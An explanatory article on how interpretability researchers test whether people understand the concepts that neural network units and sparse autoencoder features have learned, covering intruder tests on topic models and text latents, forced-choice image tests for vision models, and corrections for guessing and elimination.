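# Measuring whether people can understand the concepts a model has learned

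## What it means to test whether a person understands a learned concept

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs are right. The network also develops internal quantities that rise on some inputs and stay near zero on others. One may rise on text in Arabic script, another on pictures of dogs. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of neural networks, often call these quantities learned concepts. To test whether people can understand the concepts, researchers show them some examples or a description, ask them to pick, predict or sort, and count the right answers.

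The results matter because people want to act on them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) lists safety assessments, bias detection and model editing among the tasks that could rely on written descriptions of a network's parts. An appealing but wrong description would do harm in all of them.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

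Suppose one layer of a small network has only two neurons, A and B. For every text the network reads, each neuron takes on a number, called its activation. Recipes raise A's activation, tennis reports raise B's, and texts about a broken promise raise both. Someone who looks only at A will find that it responds to both recipes and broken promises. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated kinds of input, is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-page requests and Korean text.

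The broken promises are easy to find if we look at both neurons together. If we write the two activations as a pair, recipes move the pair along the direction (1, 0), tennis along (0, 1) and broken promises along (0.7, 0.7). Each of these directions is a feature, so the layer holds three features in two neurons. This is an example of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

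In a real layer nobody knows the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for them. It rewrites the layer's list of activations, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant offset, each d is a direction, and each f is the activation of that feature on the current input. The number of directions, m, is usually far larger than the number of neurons. The autoencoder is trained to get close to x and, in the version that Bricken and colleagues used, with a penalty on the total of the f's, so that nearly all of them are zero on any one input. Suppose a text produces the activations (2.1, 2.1) in the two-neuron layer. The autoencoder could represent them as 2.1 units of recipe plus 2.1 units of tennis, a total of 4.2, or as 3 units of broken promise, a total of 3. The penalty favours broken promise. This would be wrong if the text were an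 article about what tennis players cook, so the method relies on features like recipe and tennis rarely being active together.

Researchers use "latent" for a feature that a sparse autoencoder has found. Below, "unit" means any single quantity that a test is about, whether a neuron or a feature. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. The tests work either way, because they require only a number that varies with the input.

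### Four things a score may reflect

Suppose a volunteer gets seven in ten questions about the broken-promise unit right. The unit, the explanation, the volunteer and the model can each succeed or fail separately, so this one score can't be used to judge all four.

The unit may not respond to one coherent kind of input. Coherence requires what Bricken and colleagues call specificity (when the unit is active, the text should usually be about a broken promise) and sensitivity (when the text is about a broken promise, the unit should usually be active). It also depends on how narrowly the concept is defined. A unit that responds to the broken promises of both politicians and parents is coherent for someone who asks about promises, but mixed for someone who wants to separate politics from family life. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, therefore define "one concept per unit"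 only relative to a set of concepts that the researcher has fixed at a stated level of detail. They add that the evidence also depends on the test texts, who writes the explanation and who judges it.

An explanation can be bad even when the unit it explains is easy to understand. "Explanation" here means whatever a researcher shows to convey the unit's meaning, such as example inputs, synthetic images, heatmaps or a written description. Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways a written description can fail. The description "years between 2000 and 2003" fails in the first way if the neuron does not activate on "2001", and in the second if it activates on "pizza". Many scoring methods begin by having a language model write a one-sentence description, so a low score may reflect a poor description rather than a unit that is hard to understand. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability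 without explanations*, object to mixing the two. They also doubt that an intelligible unit must have a meaning that can be put briefly into words; for them it is enough that a person can intuitively tell the inputs that activate it from those that do not. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, similarly distinguish the quality of a set of concepts from how well an explanation communicates them to its users.

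A person may not understand even an accurate description of a coherent unit, because they lack the background or the time, or interpret the words differently. As Huang and colleagues point out, English leaves it unclear whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, so explanations often need further explanation. It is harder to notice when a person seems to understand a concept but doesn't. For example, a volunteer asked to identify texts about broken promises will do quite well by answering "yes" to every sad text, without having understood anything about promises.

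Finally, the model may not use the unit in the way that the explanation suggests. A sparse autoencoder learns only from activations, so its features could in theory reflect patterns in the training text and have no bearing on what the network does, as Bricken and colleagues concede. Huang and colleagues distinguish the concepts that a network encodes from those that it uses. They test for use by intervening on a task that the model performs perfectly, such as completing "The year after Y is". They run the model on one year and record a neuron's activation, then run it on a different year and overwrite the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should switch to fit the first run. For the imaginary unit, one might set its activation to zero while the model continues a letter from a disappointed friend, and see whether the continuation is less reproachful.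 Such a test involves no volunteers, and people's skill at recognising broken promises cannot replace it. Zhang and Wang likewise hold that their own criteria for an interpretable set of features are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which depends on what later layers do with the features.

High scores are more informative than low ones. A person is unlikely to score high on well-made questions unless the unit is fairly coherent and they have understood something of it. A low score may come from an incoherent unit, an unclear explanation or an inattentive volunteer, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

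### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers have argued at length over what it means to understand something, and researchers who work on explaining AI systems have no agreed definition either. One practical option is to define understanding by what a person can do. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, uses a definition of this type, under which a person understands something if and only if they have one or more abilities related to understanding it, from recognising content up to designing it. A parallel view treats concepts themselves as abilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the concept CAT might amount to the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them.

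Four abilities matter most when testing whether a person understands a unit in a network. The person may be able to recognise new inputs that activate the unit, predict how strongly it will be active and on which words, predict the model's output from what the unit does, and apply the concept in their own decisions without the model. A person can easily have some of these abilities without the others. For example, someone may sort texts about broken promises without error but not know that the unit is most active on the last word of the sentence. Someone else may know that too, but still be unable to predict whether the model will continue with an apology or an accusation.

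All four need cases the person has not seen before. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) observes that memorising a textbook may be enough to pass an exam but not to solve related problems that the book does not contain. Similarly, a volunteer who sees the same texts in the lesson and in the test may only be remembering them.

*Why We Care About Understanding*, a draft paper by Queloz and Beckmann (2026), argues against philosophers who equate understanding with competence. It treats competence as a matter of behaviour and understanding as a matter of how a mind is organised. On this view, a person understands a domain by having a mental model of how its parts fit together, one that allows prediction. The paper separates understanding from competence because observers usually see only a small part of a person's performance, often under routine conditions, and what looks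 like stable competence may collapse when conditions change. A twenty-question test also shows only a small part of what a person can do. If all twenty questions contrast a broken promise with a bread recipe, full marks are weak evidence of understanding, and the remedy is to include cases that a person with a shallow rule would get wrong. The score can be treated as evidence of understanding without assuming that understanding is just a high score.

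### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

How much a test can show also depends on who takes it and how closely it resembles the task the understanding is for. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations into three kinds.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing a real task. For instance, doctors make diagnoses with the help of an explanation, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a comparison with explanations written by other people, since a machine's explanation may be better than none but worse than a colleague's. Such studies are slow, and experts are expensive.

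Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task that laypeople can do. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples: people choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or say how the input would have to change for the output to change. Choosing between explanations measures which one people prefer, which may not be the one that helps them. Doshi-Velez and Kim class finding the example that does not belong as a form of output prediction, because people must distinguish the model's real output from a corrupted version.

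Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal measure, such as the number of features active on each input. It suits cases where earlier experiments with people have already shown the measure to be a good substitute. The scheme predates the practice of asking one language model to grade explanations written by another, but that practice fits this category too. Paulo and Belrose likewise judge such graders by how well their scores agree with human judgement.

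Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, the evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who says that a feature helps moderators find abusive messages should run an experiment with moderators. Most tests of learned concepts are human-grounded, so they support claims about recognition or prediction in a simplified setting.

### One imaginary unit, several tests

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a latent that seems to respond to text about a broken promise. An intruder item for this latent, built as Paulo and Belrose describe, contains five short texts. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, does not. In the four texts, the words on which the latent is active are in bold. In the intruder, random words are in bold.

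1. He swore he would be at the recital, and **the seat stayed empty**.
2. The mayor had pledged a library. Four years on, **the lot is still gravel**.
3. She was going to pay me back by Friday. **That was in March**.
4. The train was late again and **there was nowhere** to sit.
5. They guaranteed delivery before Christmas, and the box **came in January**.

The subject has to find the intruder, which is the fourth text. Paulo and Belrose draw the intruder from texts that activate a different latent, and take the four activating texts from the same tenth of the latent's activation range so that strong and weak cases do not mix. The subject sees no written description and has to infer the concept from the four activating texts, so the score depends on the unit and the subject but not on the wording of a description. The result also depends heavily on the choice of intruder. A late train is also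 a disappointment, so a subject who is looking only for disappointment may miss it, but the same subject would have passed if the intruder had been a recipe.

A forced choice between two options makes the contrast sharper. The subject studies several texts that activate the latent, then chooses which of two new texts also activates it: "My brother never rang, though he said he would" or "My brother never rings, and I have stopped expecting it." Both are about a brother who does not call, but only the first contains a promise. The intruder item is also a forced choice, among five options.

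In an activation prediction task, the subject reads a description of a latent, such as "text about a broken promise", and then a new sentence, such as "Dad promised us the lake, and Sunday came and went." The subject then gives each word a number for how active the latent will be on it. The description doesn't specify whether the high number should go to "promised" or to "went", where it becomes clear that the promise was broken, and two latents that differ only in this respect could receive the same description. Researchers also use two easier versions. In detection, the subject says only whether the text activates the latent at all, and in fuzzing, whether the marked words are the ones that activate it.

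A teaching test may leave out the description. The learner reads twenty letters one at a time, guesses whether each belongs to the category, and hears the right answer after every guess. She then classifies twenty new letters without feedback. Machine teaching, the study of how to choose examples for a learner, would try to choose letters so that five might teach as much as twenty. To see whether the learner can apply the concept, a researcher could then give her a pile of complaints and ask which ones call for an apology. Keeping the lesson separate from the test matters here, as it does in experiments on predicting a model's output. In those experiments, Poché and colleagues show explanations while the subject is learning and withhold them afterwards, because an explanation of a test item would reveal the answer.

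| Test | What the subject sees | What the subject has to do | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder item | Five texts, four of which activate the unit | Pick the one that does not | 20% |
| Forced choice with two options | Examples that activate the unit, then two new texts | Pick the new text that activates it | 50% |
| Detection | A description and a new text | Say whether the text activates the unit | 50%, if half of the texts do |
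| Activation prediction | A description and a new text | Give each word a number | A correlation of about zero with the true activations |
| Output prediction | New inputs, after a lesson on the model's behaviour | Say what the model will output | 50%, with two equally common outputs |
| Teaching test | New texts, after a lesson with feedback | Sort them into members and non-members | 50%, with two equally common groups |

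Raw percentages from different tests are hard to compare when the tests have different chance levels. The chance level is the expected score of someone who knows nothing about the unit. Suppose a subject knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. With chance level c, the expected score is k + (1 − k)c, which gives k = (score − c) / (1 − c). A score of 60% corresponds to knowing half of the items in an intruder test with five texts (c = 1/5), but a fifth of the items in a forced choice between two (c = 1/2). The model is crude because it ignores partial knowledge, as when a subject rules out three of the five texts and guesses between the other two.

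A detection test also needs a balanced mix of texts that do and don't activate the unit. If only one text in a hundred activates it, a subject who always answers "no" is right 99% of the time. Even with balanced items, a subject who has seen no explanation may beat chance by noticing, for example, that texts about broken promises are longer than the others or mention more dates. Studies of whether an explanation helps therefore need to compare people's scores not only with chance but also with the scores people reach on the same items without the explanation.

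## Finding the example that does not belong

The intruder test is older than research on the features of language models. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced it for topic models, which are statistical models that find themes in a large collection of documents. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. One topic might give high probabilities to "film", "theater" and "director", and another to "store", "market" and "advertising". The model represents each document as a mixture of topics, perhaps 70% the first and 30% the second. Until then, researchers had usually assumed that the topics meant something to people, or printed a few good-looking ones as evidence.

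### Word intrusion and topic intrusion

Chang and colleagues built each word intrusion item from the five most probable words of a topic and an intruder, a word with a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another. The high probability in another topic keeps the intruder from standing out merely because it is rare. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one did not belong. In one of their examples, "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people readily pick "apple". In another, "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", the words have nothing in common, so people guess.

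Chang and colleagues score each topic by the share of subjects who pick the planted intruder, a measure they call model precision. Someone guessing at random is right one time in six, or 17%.

One topic from the *New York Times* articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Subjects saw these words with a sixth, the planted intruder, but seven of the eight subjects picked "taxis" instead. Precision was therefore at most 1/8, below the 1/6 expected by chance. The seven saw a pattern, legislative politics, and agreed that "taxis" broke it, but the model had grouped the words differently. A score well below chance suggests that people see a pattern the model does not follow, whereas a score near chance suggests that they see none.

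Topic intrusion tests whether the mixture that the model assigns to a document makes sense. The subject reads the document's title and first few sentences and sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the document's largest topics according to the model, and the intruder is a random topic with a low share. For each subject, the score is

log (share of the true intruder / share of the topic the subject chose)

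and the topic log odds is the average over subjects. A correct choice scores log 1 = 0, which is the maximum. Suppose that the true intruder has a 1% share of the document. A subject who instead rejects a topic with a 20% share scores log(0.01/0.20) ≈ −3.0, while one who rejects a topic with a 2% share scores only about −0.7. On Wikipedia articles, "Lindy Hop", about a dance, scored high. "Book", an article that touches on history, science and commerce, scored low.

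### Better prediction with worse topics

Chang and colleagues compared three topic models. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits each document's mixture of topics separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes all the mixtures come from one distribution, in which the topics vary almost independently. The correlated topic model (CTM) also allows some topics to tend to occur in the same documents, as genetics and medicine might. The researchers fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and paid eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge each item. They had removed proper nouns because workers in early trials needed too much encyclopedic knowledge to succeed.

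Researchers at the time usually compared topic models by held-out likelihood. They fitted the model to most of the documents, here 80%, and calculated the probability it gave to the words in the rest. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, the average log likelihood was −7.387 for CTM, −7.427 for LDA and −7.436 for pLSI, so CTM gave a typical word about 4% more probability than LDA did. CTM had the best likelihood in only three of the six comparisons, but in five of them it ranked the words that actually occurred higher than the other models did.

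With human judges, CTM generally came last on both tasks, and LDA was usually the best at word intrusion. Chang and colleagues also found that precision tended to fall as likelihood rose.

The formula for likelihood shows how this can happen. A model's probability for a word in a document is

p(word | document) = Σ p(word | topic) × p(topic | document)

where the sum runs over all topics. Likelihood depends only on this total, whereas people look at one topic at a time. A topic that mixes legislation with taxis does no harm to the likelihood if the other topics and the mixture weights make up for it. Chang and colleagues also suggest that topics become more fine-grained as their number grows, and so less useful to people. For CTM they offer another possible reason, which is that the intruder may come from a topic highly correlated with the one under test. In that case, CTM's low score would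 partly reflect harder items and not worse topics.

Eight judges is also a small sample. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, calculated that comparing models requires at least fifteen people per topic for adequate statistical power. In their own experiment, a neural topic model called D-VAE scored higher than LDA on word intrusion, but LDA scored higher when people rated how related a topic's words were. D-VAE's topics contained more specialised words, and its scores rose when the researchers left out people who did not know those words.

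Hoyle and colleagues also found coherent topics that fail the test. One came from property listings ("bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "broker") and another from death notices ("condolences", "mourns", "board of directors", "esteemed"). Only 23% of subjects found the intruder in each, where guessing would give 17%, yet the death-notice topic received an average rating of 2.6 out of 3. "Board of directors" looks out of place next to "mourns", but companies place notices when a colleague dies. The topic's intrusion score was low because subjects did not think of this.

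### Word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar words. Each position in the list is called a dimension, and the test examines one dimension at a time. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained a sparse autoencoder to convert each of two standard 300-dimension embeddings, GloVe and word2vec, into one with 1,000 dimensions, most of them inactive for any given word. Each test item contained the four words with the highest values on a dimension and one intruder, a word from the bottom half of that dimension that was also in the top tenth of another. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each item, and the majority answer counted.

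People answered correctly 23% of the time on the original GloVe dimensions and 26% on the original word2vec dimensions, where guessing would give 20%. After the autoencoder, they answered correctly 68% of the time for GloVe and 75% for word2vec. An older method from *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) reached 28% and 42% on the same test.

Subramanian and colleagues point out that similar words lie close together in the original embeddings, so the embeddings do carry meaning. The individual dimensions are hard to interpret, as polysemantic neurons are, and a near-chance score shows only that these dimensions are the wrong units to look at.

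Majority votes are also more accurate than a single person. If three workers are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong options, the majority answer (with ties broken at random) is right 72% of the time. The 68% and 75% therefore can't be compared directly with averages over individuals.

Another difficulty is that a subject could choose the intruder for its grammar, without finding anything that the other words have in common. In a sample item from Faruqui and colleagues, "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity", which is also the only word that cannot be an adjective. Chang and colleagues had tried to prevent such choices by telling subjects to attend to meaning and ignore syntax and spelling.

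### Sparse autoencoder latents

Paulo and Belrose replaced the words with short texts, because many latents respond to several neighbouring words. Their items have the form of the broken-promise example above, and each text is 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. For each item, they drew the four activating texts from one randomly chosen tenth, or decile, of the latent's activation range. They averaged each latent's score over the deciles, so it also covers weak activations, which a list of top examples would leave out.

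Paulo and Belrose judged the items themselves, for 56 latents from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, which was very small even in 2025. Their average accuracy was 65%, and 78% in the highest deciles. With the correction for guessing introduced earlier, these correspond to knowing the answer to 56% and about 73% of the items. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. A language model that did the same task ranked the latents in much the same order.

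These results may not carry over to other people or larger models. Paulo and Belrose had designed the test and, unlike laypeople, knew how latents tend to behave. They also saw the same latent several times and could learn from one item to the next, although they mixed the order of the items to limit this.

The scores of single latents are noisy, since each rests on about 10 to 20 items. If a subject's true accuracy on a latent is p, the standard error of the score over n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.65 and n = 15,

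√(0.65 × 0.35 / 15) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. A latent with a true accuracy of 65% would score 80% or more about one time in six by luck alone. It would be a mistake to pick out a single latent with a score of 80% and call it more interpretable than one with 65%.

But noise of this size cannot explain the whole spread. If all 56 latents had a true accuracy of 65% and 15 items each, only about 6% would score above 80%, and about 0.3% below 30%. The actual shares were about 33% and 14%. So some latents in SmolLM2 are much easier for these subjects than others, even though the test gives only a rough estimate for each latent.

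### Intruders that also activate the latent

Paulo and Belrose varied the test to see whether a latent's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. All five texts activated the same latent, but the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength than the other four. The judge was a language model, Llama 3.1 70b, not a person.

If a latent simply switches on for broken promises, strong and weak examples should look alike, and the judge should score about 20%. If the latent instead measures how serious the broken promise is, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. The judge should also score equally well whether the odd text is a trivial case among four grave ones or the reverse.

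Llama found the intruder 51% of the time when four texts came from the highest decile and the intruder came from the lowest. It found a strong intruder among weak examples only about 13% of the time, clearly below chance. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the latents cannot be both on-off and limited to one meaning, but they also see no clear evidence that the latents measure degree.

The asymmetry may arise because four strong examples make the pattern obvious, so a weak one stands out. Four weak examples may show no clear pattern, and the single strong text may then look like the best member of the group. A judge who rules out the strong text for this reason and guesses among the rest will always be wrong. If so, the result depends as much on how clearly the four texts show a pattern as on how far the fifth departs from it.

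### What a correct answer requires

The intruder test, in which a subject picks out the word that doesn't belong, avoids the problem of bad descriptions, but the choice of intruder affects how hard the test is and which concept it tests. Suppose the five words from the topic are "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If the intruder is "apple", the subject only has to notice that the other words are animals. If it is "wolf", they have to notice that the others are domestic animals, and if it is "hen", that the others are mammals.

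Randomly chosen intruders are rarely so similar to the topic's words. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) asked philosophy students to find intruders in topics from philosophy of science journals. Accuracy fell slightly as the intruder became more similar to the topic's words. The correlation was −0.145, so similarity accounted for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. Correcting for similarity did not change the ranking of the types of topic model.

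Close intruders had a much larger effect in a test of latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) used a language model as the judge, with no human subjects. Each item showed five stretches of protein with some of their amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, highlighted. The judge was right 34% of the time, while a mechanical rule that only compared which amino acids were highlighted was right 36% of the time. In 150 items, the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid happened to match that of the other four stretches. The judge was right on 15% of these, no better than guessing, compared with 35% of other items for the same latents. It had succeeded mostly by noticing a repeated amino acid, and showed no sign of recognising the biological context.

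The highlighting can also reveal the intruder. When Jedryszek and Crook placed the intruder's highlights at random, a program given only the highlight positions could find the intruder 80% of the time, because the genuine stretches were centred on a highlighted amino acid. When they instead copied the intruder's highlight pattern from another genuine example, the program's accuracy fell to the chance level of 20%. Paulo and Belrose also highlighted random tokens in their intruders. Since many latents are active on several tokens in a row, scattered highlights could have revealed some intruders, though it is unclear how often.

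Even with a close intruder and no such cues, the subject only has to decide which of five texts fits least well. They don't have to say what the other four share, or judge whether a new text, seen on its own, would activate the unit. In *Word Equations* (2020), a study of word embeddings, people found the intruder more often when they also saw a label for the dimension, such as "ant", so the label evidently gave them information that the four example words had not. Asking subjects to explain their choice would help show which rule they used. *Xetrieval* (2026), a study of features in document search, asks its language-model judge why the intruder does not fit, but its measure is the accuracy of the choice. A person who picks out the late train from four broken promises gets full marks whether they noticed that nobody promised anything or only that the other texts are about people letting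 someone down.

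## Choosing which image activates a unit

An intruder item contains both the examples and the question. Researchers who study image models usually separate the two, asking people to make a forced choice between two new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this task for Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs.

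Inception V1 is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which tests every position in an image for the same small patterns. Each pattern has its own map of activations, with one number per position. Borowski and colleagues treated each map as one unit and averaged its values to get one activation per image.

To make an item, they ranked 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, by how strongly each one activated the unit. They took ten images from the top 200 and ten from the bottom 200, using nine of each ten as references and the tenth as a query image. The subject saw the weakly activating references on the left, the strongly activating ones on the right and the two query images in the middle. She clicked on the query image she thought also activated the unit strongly, rated her confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer. Subjects didn't need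 to know anything about networks. The experimenter told laypeople that the references were a computer program's favourite and non-favourite images.

### Photographs and synthetic images

The references were either photographs or synthetic images. Researchers make the synthetic images with a method called feature visualization, in which they start from random noise and gradually change the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The results look noisy unless researchers add constraints that favour more natural-looking pictures.

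The argument for synthetic images is that photographs also show things that don't affect the unit's activation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show birds, and a viewer couldn't tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky behind them. A synthetic image should contain only what raises the activation.

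Borowski and colleagues included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised when they worked better. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with CNNs judged 45 units. They were right 92 ± 2% of the time with photographs, 82 ± 4% with synthetic images and close to 50% without references (the margins are two standard errors). They also reached correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs.

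A second experiment used 80 units and 23 subjects, 13 of them laypeople. With nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating references, accuracy was 91 ± 3% for photographs and 72 ± 4% for synthetic images. After the correction for guessing, these scores correspond to knowing the answer to 82% and 44% of the items. Experts did no better than laypeople. When subjects saw only one strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images, so most of the advantage of photographs came from seeing more of them.

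The query images were photographs, which may have given reference photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues argue that natural images are the right test because people want to know how a unit behaves on them. This is reasonable, but a subject can do well on such a test without knowing what drives the unit. If all nine references show birds and only one query image does, she will choose correctly whether she thinks the unit responds to birds or to feathers.

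### Hiding part of an image

In the next experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), both query images came from the same photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of Inception V1 and covered part of the image with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They tried every position for the square and kept the two copies that activated the unit most and least. The subject had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. With the feather unit, the square might cover a bird's wing in one copy and its feet in the other. Both copies still show a bird, so it now matters whether the subject has understood that the unit responds to feathers.

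Each of the five conditions had 50 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk who answered 18 main items. One group saw nine synthetic references, one saw nine photographs, and one saw a mixture. A fourth group saw photographs in which everything except the most important patch was blurred. The last group saw no references.

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
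| Photographs, mixed or blurred | 66% to 67% |

All four kinds of reference helped a little, and none was significantly better than the others. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore found no evidence that synthetic images give people a better understanding of what causes an activation.

The group without references probably beat chance because photographs usually have a main subject, and the network often responds to some part of it. Always picking the copy in which the main object is less covered would score 63% on these items, as would always picking the copy where the square hides the more uniform area. Neither rule requires any knowledge of the unit. If we use 60% instead of the chance level in the formula for guessing, the synthetic references gave people the answer to only (0.67 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 18%, of the items.

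Some of the difficulty came from the test items. A square of fixed size can't neatly cover the part of the image that matters, and in some pairs the two copies had similar activations, which tended to lower accuracy. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers. Because the items were hard, the 67% may understate what people had understood about these units. But this difficulty affects all the conditions equally, so it doesn't explain why the blurred photographs, which show people exactly where to look, helped no more than the ordinary ones.

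### Less extreme images

Borowski and colleagues chose query images from the two ends of the ranking to find out how well people could do at best. They warned that results might be worse for less extreme images. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this as part of a much larger experiment, with 767 units from nine models and 76,000 valid responses. When the references were photographs and the query images came from the extremes, people chose correctly about 80% of the time.

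For two of the models, the researchers then repeated the task with the same references but took the query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and almost to chance with synthetic references. A high score on the easy items did not guarantee a high score on the harder ones, so the easy test does not reliably show which units people understand more generally.

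The harder items would be unfair if a unit responded to one kind of image at the top of its range and to another kind further down. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, and they conclude that the extreme and less extreme images probably reflect the same behaviour. This is weak evidence, because a unit that responds strongly to dogs and moderately to foxes could also have a smooth distribution. In the intruder tests on text, Paulo and Belrose's language-model judge could often tell the weakest examples of a latent from the strongest. Whether or not the behaviour changes across the range, someone who has seen only the strongest examples can't predict what the unit does over most of it.

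### Choosing by elimination

When Borowski and colleagues looked through their items afterwards, they were often surprised that people had found the right image and couldn't say how. Three of their subjects said the weakly activating references were important to their decisions.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people could do with only the weakly activating references to guide them. They used items from the 2023 study for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which is a newer design that splits an image into patches. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, at about position 25,000 of 50,000. These images reveal little or nothing about what the unit responds to, so accuracy should have been 50%. It was 60.0%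 for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

Their explanation is that subjects can answer by elimination. In one item, the weakly activating reference images show that the unit is not a corn detector, but it is hard to say what the strongly activating ones have in common. A subject can reject a query image that looks like the weakly activating references and choose the other one without knowing what activates the unit.

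The control doesn't prove that elimination caused the whole excess over 50%. Images from the middle of the ranking may still contain faint traces of the concept, or subjects may be able to infer something about the answer from the query images alone. The second possibility looks unlikely, since Borowski and colleagues' subjects were close to chance when they saw only the query images, although with a different network.

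A person who chooses by elimination can't say what activates the unit, although researchers usually take a high score to mean that she can. Elimination is arguably a kind of understanding, because the images at the bottom of the ranking usually have activations well below zero, and someone who learns what they have in common has learned something true about the unit.

Elimination also makes it harder to compare models, because a small difference in scores can reverse or disappear depending on how we correct for elimination. In the original experiment, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the control scores, which reverses the order, leaving 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32. If we use the control scores as the chance levels in the formula for guessing, both models score about 57%.

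### Clicking on the feature

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and tested about 6,000 of the resulting features. For each feature, the subject saw a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs and nine heatmaps showing where in the photographs the feature was active, but no weakly activating images. In the first task, the subject saw a new photograph and clicked where she expected the feature to be. Colin and colleagues use the term "localizability" for how well people do this.

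To score a click, they made a heatmap of the new photograph with RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the clicked pixel's, so that p = 1 for a click on the pixel with the highest value.

The trouble with using p itself as the score is that it means different things for different features. If a feature is active only on a small spot, a click with p = 0.7 may be somewhere in the background. If it is active over half the picture, the same p is well inside the active area. Colin and colleagues therefore use the mean heatmap value as a fixed point. Let m be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the mean. The score s should be 0 at p = 0, 0.5 at p = m and 1 at p = 1. Joining these points with two straight lines gives

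s = 0.5 × p / m, if p < m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a feature responds to dogs' ears, and the new photograph shows a dog on a lawn. The ears take up little space, so 80% of the pixels are below the mean, and m = 0.8. The subject clicks on the top of the dog's head, close to an ear, at a pixel with p = 0.9. Her score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 / 0.2) = 0.75. If she had clicked on a patch of lawn with p = 0.4, she would have scored 0.5 × (0.4 / 0.8) = 0.25.

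Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance level, but it is the score of a click on a pixel of average heat, which is not the same as the average score of random clicks. A random click lands below the mean with probability m, where it scores 0.25 on average, and otherwise scores 0.75 on average. Its expected score is therefore

0.25m + 0.75(1 − m) = 0.75 − 0.5m

This is 0.35 for the dog's ears and 0.5 for a feature with half of the pixels below the mean. Blind clicking therefore gets different scores for different features, so the scale lacks the common chance level it was designed to have.

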